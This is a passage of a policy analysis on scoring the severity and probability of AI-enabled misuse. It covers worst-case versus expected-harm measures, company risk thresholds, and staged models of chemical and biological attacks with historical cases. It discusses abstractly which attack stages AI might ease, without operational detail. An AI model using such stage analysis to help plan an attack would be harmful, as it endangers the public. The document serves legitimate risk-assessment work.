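The toll in the worst-affected country is still worth recording alongside the worldwide total. Two hundred serious injuries spread across Europe would put little strain on its hospitals, but the same number on a small island could leave many victims without treatment and cause further deaths.

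### Harms that recur

Registers also handle repeated harms poorly. In the older methodology paper, officials assessed only single events. They listed linked risks, which share a cause or trigger each other, and compound risks, which worsen each other without sharing a cause, but scored neither kind of scenario. The 2026 edition goes somewhat further by including 8 linked scenarios, but a criminal method can also spread from one group to the next for years.

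The UK Government calls continuous, long-term harms "chronic" and assesses them separately, so the register can omit very large losses. For example, officials removed serious and organised crime from the register because they classed it as a chronic risk, although the Cabinet Office estimates that it costs at least £37 billion a year. A single event that cost as much would be rated level 5.

The methodology paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry suggests a good solution, which is to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period. The 40,000 frauds in the earlier comparison of legal definitions cost $3 billion in total, but the average fraud costs $75,000 and is far down in level 1. An assessor can score the scenario "AI-assisted fraud rises by $3 billion within a year" at level 4. She should label it as a yearly total, though, because stopping 40,000 frauds takes different safeguards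 from stopping one explosion.

The UK lists artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, and officials who update its risk register must now also show how AI worsens sudden events. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the new scenarios for cyberattacks on data, water and police systems to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

### What emergency planners can ignore

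Emergency planners care mainly about consequences. A city needs hospital beds and water tankers after a disaster whatever caused it, so officials try to avoid listing several scenarios with similar effects. According to the methodology paper, they could leave out a risk because its impact resembled that of a more likely one.

An AI assessor who kept only the more likely of two scenarios at the same severity level could miss a dangerous capability. A chemical attack and a cyberattack might each kill 300 people and both be at level 4, but the attackers would need help with completely different tasks. The assessor would test the model only on the tasks for the more likely attack.

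The paper's rule for including deliberate attacks is also a poor fit for AI misuse. It requires either credible evidence that potential attackers have both the intent and the capability, or a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. The concern is often a group that has the intent but would get the capability only from the next model. By the time officials had evidence of that capability, the developer would already have released the model.

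## Planning for the worst credible case, the most likely case or the average

An assessor can place an outcome on a severity scale only after choosing the outcome, and one pathway usually has several. Suppose a criminal group tries once a year to shut down a region's ambulance dispatch system (the figures are invented):

| Result of the attempt | Chance | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt fails | 80% | 0 |
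| Dispatch stops for a few hours | 16% | 2 |
| Dispatch stops for several days | 3.9% | 30 |
| The malware spreads to other regions | 0.1% | 1,000 |

On the UK's scale, a successful attack could be at level 1, 2 or 4. The threat model has to say which outcome its score describes, and there are four main candidates:

- **Most likely harm** is the outcome with the highest probability. Here it is no deaths, or two deaths if the assessor looks only at successful attacks.
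- **The reasonable worst case**, which the UK register uses, is the most severe plausible outcome. Here it is 1,000 deaths if planners regard a chance of 1 in 1,000 as plausible, and 30 if they don't.
- **Expected harm** is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by probability. Here it is (0.16 × 2) + (0.039 × 30) + (0.001 × 1,000), or about 2.5 deaths a year.
- **The probability of exceedance** is the chance that harm passes a stated amount in a stated period. The chance of more than 50 deaths in a year is 0.1%.

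The rarest outcome contributes one of the 2.5 expected deaths, although it would happen about once in a thousand years.

### Two pathways ranked four ways

The choice matters most when an assessor compares pathways. Suppose pathway A succeeds in 10% of years and kills 5 people, while pathway B succeeds in 0.05% of years and kills 20,000. Expected deaths are 0.5 a year for A and 10 a year for B. Nobody would know B's probability exactly, so the table also shows the results if it is half or twice the estimate. For the reasonable worst case, the assessor ignores any event with a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000.

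| Outcome scored | A | B at 0.025% | B at 0.05% | B at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely harm in a year | 0 deaths | 0 deaths | 0 deaths | 0 deaths |
| Reasonable worst case | 5 deaths | Ignored | Ignored | 20,000 deaths |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths in a year | 0% | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The most likely harm in any given year is zero for both attacks, because in most years neither happens. If the assessor considers only successful attacks, B scores 20,000 and A scores 5, however improbable B is. If she asks which attack is more likely to happen, A comes first. People who say they plan for "the most likely case" could mean any of these.

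Under the reasonable worst case, A ranks first until B's probability reaches the cut-off, when B's score jumps from zero to 20,000 deaths. A twofold error in the very rough estimate of B's probability can therefore reverse the ranking. Lowering the cut-off would include B, but some other pathway would then be just below the new cut-off.

B ranks first by expected harm in all three columns. A would overtake it only if B's probability were below 0.0025%, a twentieth of the original estimate. This break-even figure is often more useful than the estimate itself, because an assessor who has no idea whether 0.05% is right may still be fairly sure that it isn't twenty times too high.

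The probability of exceedance depends on the severity threshold. A's probability is zero at a threshold of 50 deaths, but at a threshold of 3 deaths it is 10%, compared with 0.05% for B. The measure also doesn't reflect how far an event exceeds the threshold, so B's probability would be the same if it killed 20 million people.

Experience won't correct a bad choice quickly, because an official who serves for ten years has about a 65% chance of seeing A happen and a 0.5% chance of seeing B.

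### What emergency planners and nuclear regulators chose

The reasonable worst case appeals to emergency planners because they need to know how much harm to prepare for. A health service that prepared for pathway B's average of 10 deaths a year would be overwhelmed in a year with 20,000. Planners also do not have to prepare for every disaster that somebody can imagine, because the worst case has to be reasonable.

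The drawback is that one scenario represents a whole range. Before Covid-19, the UK prepared mainly for pandemic influenza. In 2024, the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and consider how to prevent or limit an emergency as well as how to cope with it. The last point is especially relevant to AI misuse, because a death toll is enough to work out how many hospital beds a country needs, but an AI developer needs to know which stage of the attack its system could make easier.

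American nuclear regulators took a similar approach in the 1950s and 1960s, when they judged reactors against the "maximum credible accident", typically a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. They had too little operating experience to estimate probabilities, and a single defined accident gave engineers a clear basis for design. But calling an accident "credible" was still a judgement about its probability, made without a number, and focusing on one dramatic failure drew attention away from combinations of small ones.

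In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed plotting the size of a radioactive release against how often it might happen, and accepting larger releases only if they were rarer. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 then estimated the probabilities of many accidents, an approach engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. It combines event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault, with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025).

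The 1975 analysts concluded that small pipe breaks and routine upsets contributed more to the risk than the large break that regulators had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults that the operators misread, including a valve that stuck open.

Regulators now often use a frequency-consequence curve, or F/N diagram. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. For pathways A and B together, the curve is at 10.05% up to 5 deaths and at 0.05% from there to 20,000. On ordinary axes, the area under it is

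(5 × 0.1005) + (19,995 × 0.0005) = 10.5 expected deaths a year

which is the sum of the two pathways' averages. The curve therefore contains both the expected harm and the probability of exceeding any threshold, and a reader can see whether the average comes from many small events or one enormous one.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which sets a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. An accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, so the limit is much stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be.

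The probabilistic approach has its own weaknesses. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The method also transfers imperfectly from equipment failures to misuse, because attackers look for the weakest part of a system and change their plans when somebody strengthens it. A frequency estimated from past attacks can be out of date as soon as the defences or the available tools change.

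### Limits on probability as well as harm

Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies should nevertheless set risk thresholds. Their main reason is that a limit on risk applies directly to harm to society, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Measuring different dangers in a common unit would also help companies treat them consistently. For example, a company that accepts one expected death a year from cyberattacks would have to explain why it accepts ten from biological weapons.

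A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk was acceptable all along instead of acting on an inconvenient estimate. Because the limit applies to the result, the company is still free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

A company that can't change the limit may be tempted to lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors, or asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total directly. This should help with deliberate bias but less with shared ignorance, which is considerable.

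Bad estimates matter less when there are two risk limits instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will rarely move a plant from broadly acceptable to unacceptable.

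Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, want each developer to commit to a "risk tolerance", preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. They give the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". But this example isn't really a product. It limits the probability of one amount of harm, and the difference can decide the result:

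| Rule | A: 10% chance of 5 deaths | B: 0.05% chance of 20,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 expected death a year | Passes | Fails |
| No more than a 0.1% yearly chance of over 50 deaths | Passes | Passes |

The second rule lets B through because it ignores deaths beyond the fifty-first. But the first rule treats one death every year as equal to a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, and many people would find the small chance of 100,000 deaths worse. A developer could avoid both problems by setting several limits, for example at 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, with the allowed probability falling faster than the death toll rises.

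When nobody can quantify severity, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as a yearly chance of at most 10% that somebody damages critical infrastructure with the help of a large language model. Aviation has a good limit of this kind. The US regulator requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. This scenario is specific enough that the missing death toll hardly matters. "Damage critical infrastructure" is much vaguer, since it could mean one broken pump or a national blackout.

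Once a developer has set a tolerance, it can use test results to work out what safeguards it needs. Suppose it tolerates a 0.1% yearly chance of a certain attack, and a model's test results imply a 0.4% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least three-quarters of the risk. Campos and colleagues propose that the developer stop work if it can't achieve that.

### Fixing the severity and asking for the probability

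Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, fixed the severity first and then asked people for the probability. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the organisation that ran the study, gives these medians for the experts:

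| Condition | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected closed models and compulsory screening by gene-synthesis companies | 0.4% |

Because every expert answered about the same severity, their figures are comparable and the effect of the safeguards is easy to see. The Delphi study in the previous section lacked this advantage because its experts could classify harm as "catastrophic" based on either deaths or financial losses.

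Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the panel's forecast should now be 1.5%, because the experts might have answered differently had they known how soon AI would pass the test. A conditional forecast also doesn't measure uplift, because a world in which AI passes a hard test early probably has faster AI progress in general, which could raise the risk in other ways.

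A later survey suggests that the surprise didn't raise the baseline much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, thresholds that imply $10 million per death. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Pathway B still had the highest expected harm unless its estimated probability was twenty times too high, and disagreement this wide makes an error of that size quite possible.

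Some of the same people changed their answers when they saw better evidence. In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with access to language models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The median forecast for the group with language models had been 27%. After learning the results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median forecast for the outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones. When respondents were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for the outbreak was 0.7%.

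"Human-caused" is also broader than misuse. The later survey explicitly included laboratory accidents in that category, so an assessor can't treat the 0.3% as the probability of an attack.

The probability that deaths will exceed a fixed threshold doesn't give the expected harm either. The rise in the expert panel's forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% represents at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, because the event involves at least 100,000 deaths, but the average could be far higher. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers a related case, in which AI helps more science graduates with laboratory work and attack planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.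 With that average, the rise in the panel's forecast would represent about 17,000 extra expected deaths a year instead of 1,200. Anyone who elicits a probability this way should therefore also ask how many people would die if the event happened.

### Whether extreme outcomes crowd out likelihood

In 2026, several critics argued that people who write about AI risk focus on the size of a disaster and neglect its probability. For example, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that "the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability" and warns that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction.

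The arithmetic supports this warning. An event that killed all 8 billion people would match pathway B's 10 expected deaths a year if its yearly probability were about 1 in 800 million. If an assessor guesses one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, far above B's. If the guess is one in a billion, the toll is 8, slightly below B's. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities, so the ranking depends entirely on the guess.

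The article's example of good practice is the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They took the possibility seriously, calculated that the reaction would die out, and carried out the first test three years later. Their discipline is admirable, but attackers' choices can't be calculated the way a physical reaction can.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar distinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because the system is purely physical and they can count past impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no dependable theory, so a stated probability is only somebody's judgement. The essay's objection applies only to extinction, and one of its authors advises a different expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute.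 Still, the difference is one of degree, and deliberate epidemics with 100,000 deaths also have very few precedents.

The "crowding out" complaint comes from a Breakthrough Journal article arguing that far-fetched extinction scenarios have displaced plausible catastrophes. It cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because the world has too few warheads, even though hundreds of millions of people could die. The study is a good example of an absurdly high severity threshold excluding a terrible outcome, but it's weaker evidence that developers neglect ordinary misuse. Developers' published thresholds start at thousands of deaths or fewer, and most of their work on biological and cyber threats concerns human attackers.

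People may also overrate AI risks because those risks are new. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote the risk analyst James Hammitt, who says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear unfamiliar ones. This is a reason to check the estimates, though it doesn't show that they are too high.

The usual reply is that very large consequences deserve attention even at tiny odds, as Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* argues briefly. On its own, this reply has no stopping point, because any scenario qualifies if its consequences are bad enough. A better reply depends on how harm is distributed. With a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme events account for most of the total, so the typical event is a poor guide to it. In an invented example, every successful attack kills at least 10 people, and

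chance of more than x deaths = (10 ÷ x)^1.1

Half of these attacks kill fewer than 19 people, but the average is 110, and the worst 1% account for about two-thirds of all deaths. If there have been 20 such attacks, there is an 82% chance that none of them belonged to that worst 1%. In that case, an assessor who relied on the record would plan only for smaller attacks.

Natural epidemics seem to follow a similar pattern. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Most years have no such pandemic, so a planner who prepared for a typical year would prepare for almost nothing. The Center for Global Development, which published the work, explains that records of the most severe epidemics are too sparse to use alone, so the researchers filled the gaps with simulated events, as specialists in floods and earthquakes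 do. AI-assisted attacks may have a different distribution, since attackers may fail in ways that natural diseases don't.

The same mathematics partly supports the critics, because an average dominated by rare disasters is the figure that matters most but also the one that assessors know least about. If the exponent in the example is 1.5 instead of 1.1, the typical death toll barely changes, at about 16, but the average falls from 110 to 30, and the worst 1% of attacks account for only about a fifth of the deaths. Data from twenty past attacks often wouldn't be enough to tell which exponent is right.

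For AI misuse, it seems best for assessors to report the probability of exceeding two or three stated death tolls, with a range for each, and to use a reasonable worst case only to decide which stages to test. They should also report expected harm, with its break-even probability. If a scenario ranks first only because someone guessed its probability was one in a million instead of one in a billion, assessors should leave it out of the ranking and study it separately.

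## Chemical and biological pathways: what separates few casualties from many

To decide which stages to test, an assessor needs a list of them and some idea of which ones determine how many people are harmed. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide the pathway into six stages and name the main kind of barrier at each.

### Six stages and their barriers

| Stage | What it covers | Main barrier |
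|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Planning the attack | Information |
| Acquisition | Obtaining what the plan requires | Physical, plus screening by suppliers |
| Enhancement | Making the agent more dangerous | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Turning the agent into a usable, stable weapon | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Reaching the intended victims | Physical and operational |
| Evasion | Avoiding screening, disease surveillance and identification | Institutional |

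Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Someone without it can read everything published about a laboratory task and still fail at it.

Anterola and colleagues adapted their list from five stages used by OpenAI: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They added enhancement and evasion but did not keep a separate stage for magnification, which means production at scale. This omission is a problem for assessing severity, because the amount produced is one of the limits on a death toll. The simplest fix is to count production at scale as part of formulation.

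Two other stages, enhancement and evasion, don't fit neatly into a sequence. An attacker who uses a known agent, as the novice does in the main scenario, may skip enhancement. Evasion isn't really a last step, since supplier screening happens during acquisition and identification may come months after the attack. An attacker who fails to escape the police may still have killed people.

The model covers only biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that AI risk assessments often cover only the most serious dangers, such as pandemics, and leave out chemical weapons and toxins. Most of the model's stages apply reasonably well to a chemical attack, although enhancement has no close equivalent.

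### Why the later stages limit the death toll

Someone who makes a small amount of a harmful substance may be able to hurt a few people nearby. To hurt a thousand, an attacker must produce enough of it, keep it effective until it is used, and deliver it to that many people. A serious failure at any of these steps keeps the toll low. The steps also depend heavily on equipment, practice and organisation, where written advice helps less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that better information from AI may not be enough to overcome these practical requirements.

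Specialists held similar views long before chatbots existed. *Chemical Biological Radiological Nuclear terrorism*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, quotes David Franz, a former head of a US Army research institute for infectious diseases. He thought that an effective mass-casualty attack would take either state sponsorship or a fairly large, well-funded and technically very competent terrorist programme. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) summarises a more recent US National Academies report, which found that physically producing what AI tools design was still a significant barrier.

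The probability that a late stage succeeds depends on how many people must be harmed for it to count as success, so the figure means little without a severity threshold. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who reaches the delivery stage has a 50% chance of harming somebody, a 10% chance of harming more than 50 people and a 1% chance of harming more than a thousand. An assessor who records "delivery: 1%" has assumed the highest threshold, perhaps without noticing. If she then uses that figure to estimate the risk of crossing California's threshold of 50 people, she will understate the risk tenfold.

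Anterola and colleagues wrote their biological scenarios at mass-casualty scale because the companies' policies are written at that scale. They acknowledge that a rule based on those scenarios would miss smaller attacks that SB 53 covers. The late-stage barriers are much more reassuring about an attack that kills thousands than about one that kills 60.

### Three past attacks

In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in a nearby town. The medical investigation, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), counted 751 cases. Forty-five people were hospitalized and nobody died. The commune's leaders apparently wanted to keep residents from voting in a county election so that their own candidates would win. The harm was limited mainly at the ideation stage, because the plan was to make voters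 ill, not kill them. Only a later criminal investigation established that the outbreak was deliberate.

In March 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Tucker's *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* gives an early count of 11 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries, and later counts of the deaths are slightly higher. The sect had money and trained scientists, and it apparently meant to kill many people. Published histories generally say the attack fell short because of problems with production and delivery, the stages where Tucker also sees the main technical hurdles for terrorists. But he thinks such weapons are within reach of groups with enough scientific knowledge and money.

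In 2001, letters containing anthrax made 22 people ill in the United States, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the letters, but he died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence or the motive. Casualties were limited at the delivery stage because the letters reached few people, which the sender may have intended. Published accounts don't describe a failure at the earlier stages.

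The table places the three attacks on the UK's scale, using the bands for deaths and for casualties.

| Attack | Deaths | Ill or injured | Level by deaths | Level by casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | 0 | 751 | None | 4 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 11 (early count) | More than 5,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 22, including those who died | 1 | 2 |

Whether the Tokyo attack was a limited-casualty or a mass-casualty attack therefore depends on whether we count deaths or injuries. It killed about as many people as a bad coach crash but injured thousands, many of them only mildly. The Oregon attack would fall just short of California's threshold if hospitalization counts as a serious injury, and far short if only deaths count.

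The three cases show that people outside a state weapons programme can get through every stage and hurt somebody, and that an attack can have many victims but few deaths. They are much weaker evidence that the late stages hold down the death toll, because only the Tokyo attackers seem to have been trying to kill on a large scale. Even if all three groups had tried and failed, that would prove little, because attackers with a 63% chance of success would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time.

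We also cannot estimate a probability for any stage from these cases, because they are all attacks that reached their victims, and nobody has a full count of the plots that people abandoned at ideation or acquisition. If a biodefence scientist did send the letters, we can learn almost nothing from that case about how a novice would fare.

People also draw opposite lessons from the 1995 Tokyo attack. The usual one is that even a rich and determined group found the later stages hard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues instead that a similar group could do far more damage with AI guiding it through the steps that the Tokyo group found difficult. The attack is consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires evidence of how much AI can help at the later stages.

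### Multiplying the stages

As in the earlier example of the two swindlers, the chances at each stage multiply. The following figures are invented, and they leave out evasion because an attacker can cause harm without it. Suppose a group has a 0.5 chance of getting through ideation, 0.2 at acquisition and 0.2 at enhancement. The chance of completing all three is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

or one in 50. If formulation succeeds with a chance of 0.05 and delivery with a chance of 0.1, the overall chance is

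0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000.

Each figure applies only to groups that have completed the earlier stages, and using the average for all groups instead can badly understate the result. Suppose 10 of 100 groups are skilled and have a 0.5 chance of succeeding at formulation and again at delivery, while the other 90 have no chance at either. The average chance at each stage is 0.05, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0025. The real figure is 0.025, ten times higher, because only skilled groups complete formulation, and their chance at delivery is 0.5 rather than 0.05.

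Anterola and colleagues avoid this error in principle by estimating each stage for a given level of skill, assuming the earlier stages succeeded. In practice, the estimates must come from experts, and Anterola and colleagues say it is still disputed whether such estimates fully capture the links between stages. An expert asked about delivery may well picture an average group rather than the unusual one that got that far.

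### Whether early help matters little

The product formula supports a common argument about AI misuse only under certain conditions. The argument is that AI help with planning and information isn't very dangerous as long as the later stages remain difficult. In a careful version, Anterola and colleagues say that large gains at the early stages may not meaningfully change the real risk unless the later stages improve too.

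In a pure product, doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance. Raising ideation from 0.5 to 1 has exactly the same effect as raising formulation from 0.05 to 0.1. The stages differ in how far they can rise:

| Improvement | Overall chance | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| Ideation always succeeds | 0.02% | 2 |
| Acquisition always succeeds | 0.05% | 5 |
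| All three early stages always succeed | 0.5% | 50 |
| Delivery always succeeds | 0.1% | 10 |
| Formulation always succeeds | 0.2% | 20 |
| Both later stages always succeed | 2% | 200 |

A fiftyfold increase is large. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll would rise from 1 death a year to 50 if the early stages always succeeded. The success rates of the two later stages have only four times as much room to rise.

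The table also shows only the most that help could achieve. Suppose that an AI system raises the chances of success at the three early stages to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, but raises formulation only to 0.06 and delivery only to 0.11. The early help multiplies the overall chance by 8, and the later help multiplies it by about 1.3. An assessor who looked only at how much each stage could improve would have expected the opposite. Assessors also need to know how much a particular model improves each stage.

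Early help matters little under either of two conditions. The first is that the early stages are already easy for the actor. If an expert team has a 0.9 chance at each of the three, perfect help multiplies its overall chance by less than 1.4, whereas it would multiply the chance of a novice starting at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 by 50. The second is that the later stages are so unlikely to succeed that even a large multiple leaves a tiny overall chance. If formulation and delivery each had a chance of one in a thousand, perfect early stages would raise the overall chance only to one in a million. Anyone who says that early help is harmless should say which condition they believe holds, and for which actors.

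The later stages limit the overall chance of success. In the original example, no amount of early help can raise that chance above 0.5%, the product of the two later figures. If those figures doubled to 0.1 and 0.2, the limit would rise to 2%, and the same perfect planning would succeed four times as often. A developer that released a model because the later stages were hard would have to reconsider once they became easier, even if the model hadn't changed.

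### More than one route through a stage

Alternative routes raise the chance of completing a stage. Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery often allow several routes, and that a single low figure for either would then understate the danger. If delivery has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 0.27 (1 − 0.9³). Three independent routes at 0.2 each raise the chance of acquisition to about 0.49. Together, these changes raise the overall chance in the original example from 0.01% to about 0.066%, although no individual route has become easier.

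That is the largest increase three such routes could give if their successes and failures are unrelated. If the same missing skill blocks all three, three routes are no better than one. If the group has time or money for only one attempt, its chance of success is that of the best route. Anterola and colleagues do not settle how many real alternatives exist, but they suspect the number depends on the attacker's skill.

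Routes can also differ in how much harm they allow. If only one of the three delivery routes could harm a thousand people, the chance of successful delivery stays at 0.1 for that threshold, and the overall chance is about 0.024%. The other two routes count only when the threshold is lower. This is another reason the later stages are less of an obstacle to limited harm than to mass casualties.

### Easier chains and weaker attackers

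The number of difficult steps also affects who is likely to attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled whether the greater danger comes from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors. They assumed that powerful actors are rare but more likely to succeed at each step. In their model, a powerful actor is the likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

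A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of completing each step, one strong actor has a 0.9 chance, and each tries once. With six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for the weak actors combined and 0.53 for the strong one. With three steps, it is 1 for the weak actors and 0.73 for the strong one. Halving the number of steps therefore multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by 1,000 and the strong actor's by about 1.4.

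*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It judges that access to ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a similar chain easier, and argues that this effectively shortens the chain. It also acknowledges the opposing view that a biological tool adds meaningful risk only if it can affect the chain on its own, which seems too strict because several modest improvements multiply. But an actor must still complete the easier steps, and the paper describes its judgements about the steps as subjective. *Who Should We Fear More* itself finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. If ESM3 doesn't affect that step, calling the chain "shorter" exaggerates the change.

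### How durable the later barriers are

Anterola and colleagues conclude that acquisition, formulation and delivery still limit attackers, but that AI design tools and automated laboratories are eroding these physical and tacit barriers. If a machine can do work that used to require practised skill, information and access can partly replace tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general-purpose AI can already supply some tacit knowledge, and cites o3's results on the virology troubleshooting test described earlier.

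Diagnosing a problem on paper is still different from fixing it at the bench, and the test doesn't cover production at scale or delivery. None of the work that Anterola and colleagues cite as evidence of erosion shows an AI system enabling a complete attack. But the number of AI-enabled biological tools is growing fast. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count doesn't show which stages the tools affect, but it suggests that assessors should put a date on any estimate for the later stages and redo it often. Frequent updates are hard at present because most tests concern the earlier stages.

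### Transmissible agents

Harm from a transmissible agent does not scale with production and delivery as harm from other agents does, so a different threshold separates limited from mass-casualty outcomes. According to Fuller, the committee for the National Academies report expected the threat from toxins designed with AI to stay local and not reach the scale of an epidemic.

An assessor should therefore give transmissible agents their own threat model, with separate stage estimates and a separate distribution of deaths, because an average over both kinds of agent would not describe either one accurately. The distinction also limits the late-stage argument. Anterola and colleagues are reassured by the difficulty of formulation and delivery, but that reasoning applies less well to infectious agents, which they describe as the usual basis for mass-casualty scenarios.

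## Chemical and biological assessments: matching tests to the severity threshold

The severity threshold determines which attackers a chemical or biological assessment must consider, and therefore which stages and tests matter. California's line is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, for which countries reported about 7 million deaths, or 140,000 times as many people. The two lines call for different assessments:

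| | More than 50 casualties | Harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Individuals and small groups with basic training, as well as experts | Well-funded teams with expert members |
| Weapons | Known chemical and biological agents | Mostly new or enhanced transmissible agents |
| Stages to test first | Acquisition, formulation and delivery | Enhancement, then the later stages |
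| Most useful tests | Trials with novices, separately for chemistry and biology | Trials with expert teams, and long research tasks |

A test that works well for one severity threshold can be useless for the other. Suppose a model gives trained biologists no new information but helps novices avoid beginners' mistakes. A trial with experts would find no uplift, and the assessor would learn almost nothing about the 50-casualty threshold. Similarly, a model that excels at designing biological sequences could greatly help an expert team without helping someone who plans to use a known agent.

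The lower threshold also covers chemical weapons, which can kill dozens or thousands of people but don't spread from one victim to the next. An assessor who plans only for pandemics has little reason to test models on chemistry.

### What the company thresholds measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) identified one core threshold that its members' frameworks shared, with slight variations. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies' versions follow, with the two upper thresholds last.

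| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model does | Harm in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's core threshold | People with limited scientific expertise | Significantly enables them to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat | None |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly helps them create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
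| OpenAI's High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Gives meaningful help in creating known threats | None |
| Google DeepMind's first level, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Provides uplift | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic's CB-2, since May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Substitutes for scarce specialists in developing new weapons | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
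| OpenAI's Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables a novel threat, or completes the engineering work without human intervention | "highly dangerous", for the novel threat |

None of these definitions includes a number of casualties. They mostly describe the attacker's skill and the novelty of the weapon. These are easier to test than a death toll but only loosely related to it, because an expert's attack can be small and a large attack can use a known agent.

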